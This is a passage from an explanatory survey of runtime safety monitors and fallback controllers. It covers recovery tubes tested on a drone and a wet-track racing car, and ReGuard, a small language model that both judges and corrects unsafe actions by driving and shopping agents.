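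Nesti and colleagues sent the rover straight at an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms, one cycle of the laser sensor. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover weaved more, and the monitor limited its speed in the bends, but the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

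The zone sizes come from braking trials on one slippery floor, so another surface would need new trials. The side zones are small because larger ones would keep stopping the rover in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues consider them sufficient at the network's normal speed of up to 1 m/s, but the simulated attack allowed 2 m/s.

### Recovery tubes

A racing car in the middle of a corner cannot safely return to a fixed position like the pendulum or stop like the rover, so its fallback has to aim for a moving target. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, define this target as a recovery trajectory, the path that a trusted controller would follow. They build a *recovery tube* around it, which contains the states at each moment from which that controller can certainly return to the trajectory.

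A weighted distance L measures how far the machine is from the trajectory, counting errors in speed as well as position. The tube contains all states with L ≤ r. Before the machine runs, engineers verify that every state in the tube is safe, that the fallback never needs more force there than the machine has, and that L shrinks at a rate of at least γ while the fallback acts. After a handover at time τ,

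L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) × L(τ)

A machine that is inside the tube at the handover therefore stays inside and approaches the trajectory.

Wind or modelling errors may increase L by up to D per second. At the edge of the tube, the fallback reduces L by at least γr per second, so the machine stays inside if D ≤ γr. It then ends up within D/γ of the trajectory. For example, if r is 1 and γ is 0.14 per second, the machine stays inside the tube for D up to 0.14, and without disturbances its distance from the trajectory halves about every five seconds.

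The certificate requires an accurate model of the fallback's behaviour but not of the task policy's, and checking whether a state is in the tube requires evaluating only one formula. But a tube may leave out recoverable states. In an example with two state variables, where the exact recoverable set was known, Berrueta and colleagues' algorithm enlarged and bent a tube in small steps until it covered 82.9% of the set's area.

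#### Choosing the time of the handover

The monitors in earlier sections switch at the last safe moment. Berrueta and colleagues instead predict the task policy's path over the next few seconds and find the time at which it would first leave the tube. A handover at any moment before then is safe, so the system can choose the best one. It minimises a cost with three terms:

- the distance from the recovery trajectory at the handover, squared and halved;
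- the same quantity shortly afterwards if the fallback takes over, minus its value if the task policy continues;
- a penalty for an abrupt change in the commands.

A poor choice can make the handover rough, but it is still safe as long as the machine is in the tube. The search ignores times after the predicted path first leaves the tube, even if the path later re-enters, because the machine might hit something while outside. The prediction can also be wrong, so the monitor regularly checks the measured state against the tube.

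#### Comparison with barrier filters

In the first test, a simulated drone had to fly 12 m past an obstacle of uncertain size. The task policy followed the fastest path for an assumed obstacle radius of 0.3 m, which was smaller than the real radius in every trial. The fallback allowed for the largest possible radius, 0.8 m. The table shows the average flight times, average path lengths and minimum distance to the obstacle over 20 trials.

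| Method | Reached the goal | Flight time | Path length | Closest distance to obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Barrier filter with a fallback | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.40 m | 0.23 m |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.34 m | 0.15 m |

The plain barrier filter collided every time, but this is weak evidence against the method because the filter was set to avoid only the 0.3 m obstacle. The version with a fallback is a fairer comparison because it allowed for the full 0.8 m and used the same two policies. It blended their commands instead of switching between them, and its flights took longer.

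The drone never left the tubes, so it was always within 8 cm of the cautious recovery trajectory. The 22.5% saving in flight time therefore does not measure how much an aggressive policy can gain. Most of the saving probably came from avoiding the blended commands.

In seven trials, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned handover, and switching immediately to the fallback worked every time. Some gusts were stronger than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not guarantee the drone's success in those gusts.

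#### Racing in the rain

Berrueta and colleagues also tested the method on a full-size IndyNXT racing car, which drove itself around a wet track at up to 20 m/s. Neither policy was learned. The task policy planned a path along an aggressive racing line, and the fallback planned one along a cautious line. The tube depended on the car's sideways distance e from the cautious line, in metres, and the speed v at which that distance was changing, in metres per second:

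0.5e² + 1.5v² ≤ 1

A car 1 m from the cautious line with v = 0.5 is inside the tube, because the left side is 0.875. With v = 0.6 the left side is 1.04, so the car is outside.

The monitor checked the next five seconds of predicted driving about ten times a second. Before one corner, it predicted a violation in 1.68 s and scheduled the handover in 0.75 s. The 30-minute run had eight handovers. The sizes of e and v added up to between 0.25 and 0.80 just before each handover, and to less than 0.09 after each recovery.

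All eight recoveries worked, but the test included no run without the fallback, so the car might have stayed on the track anyway. The onboard software also used simplified formulas, and the theorem covers the car only if errors caused by the wet road fit within the tube's margin, which the test did not measure. The handover in the theorem is permanent, whereas the car returned to the aggressive line between recoveries. Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified rule for returning control to future work.

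### Language-model agents

Safety filters for language models usually block an unsafe output. This is enough when the output is a dangerous recipe, but an agent that acts in the world can also cause harm by doing nothing. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, the car will hit it if the model refuses to answer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the unsafe action with a corrected one. They train a small language model, ReGuard, to be both the safety critic and the fallback.

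#### Defining failure without physics

The critic needs a safety margin, but a shopping agent has no physical margin such as a robot's distance to a wall. Pandya and colleagues define the margin by the outcome of the agent's actions rather than by their wording. For the shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total cost of the items in the cart.

This is enough to create a point of no return. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart holds eight items at $16 each, and the agent can remove one item at each of the five steps before checkout. Five removals leave $48 in the cart, so the agent can still meet the budget. If it spends the first step reading reviews, four removals leave $64 and the purchase will exceed the budget. Reading reviews looks harmless, so a filter that checked each action separately would allow it.

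ReGuard learns safety values using the discounted worst-margin equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced for robots. Its input is a text description of the situation. If a proposed action's estimated value is zero or less, ReGuard generates a replacement. It combines the safety values with the word choices of an ordinary language model to keep the replacement text coherent.

#### Driving and shopping

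In the driving task, a simulated car has to pass obstacles and reach a goal. The model reads the positions of the car and obstacles as text, then steers left, right or straight on. The next table shows the results when each model chose every action itself. The reference policy used the exact state instead of text.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 85.2% | 13.2% |
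| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models were not trained for this task, and more recent ones may do better. ReGuard's critic recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover, and rated the other 44% as safe. No proof limits such errors, so the evidence for ReGuard comes entirely from tests.

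Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models without retraining it. Cars arrived safely more often with ReGuard than with any other filter they tried. They also tested LlamaGuard, an existing filter, after training it to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a real car cannot do. With this filter, the cars reached the goal no more often than they did without one.

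Adding a fallback to this filter hardly helped, even though one of the fallbacks reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. Like the braking car's one-step forecast, the filter often handed over control too late to avoid a collision.

The shopping test used eight carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within the budget in seven, and the small model ReGuard is based on did so in five without the safety training. A difference of two carts is only weak evidence that the training helped.

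#### A fallback that can only give advice

In the last test, ReGuard could only give written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, instead of controlling the car. It did so whenever the driver's intended action had a low safety value. With this advice, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs, up from 44.9%, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second driver, which followed advice only if it sounded urgent, succeeded in 41.6% of runs, up from 26.4%, but still failed in 57.1%.

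ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver rather than whether it could identify the correct action. The fallback takes control only if the driver follows the advice, so even an exact monitor could not guarantee that the car would avoid a collision.
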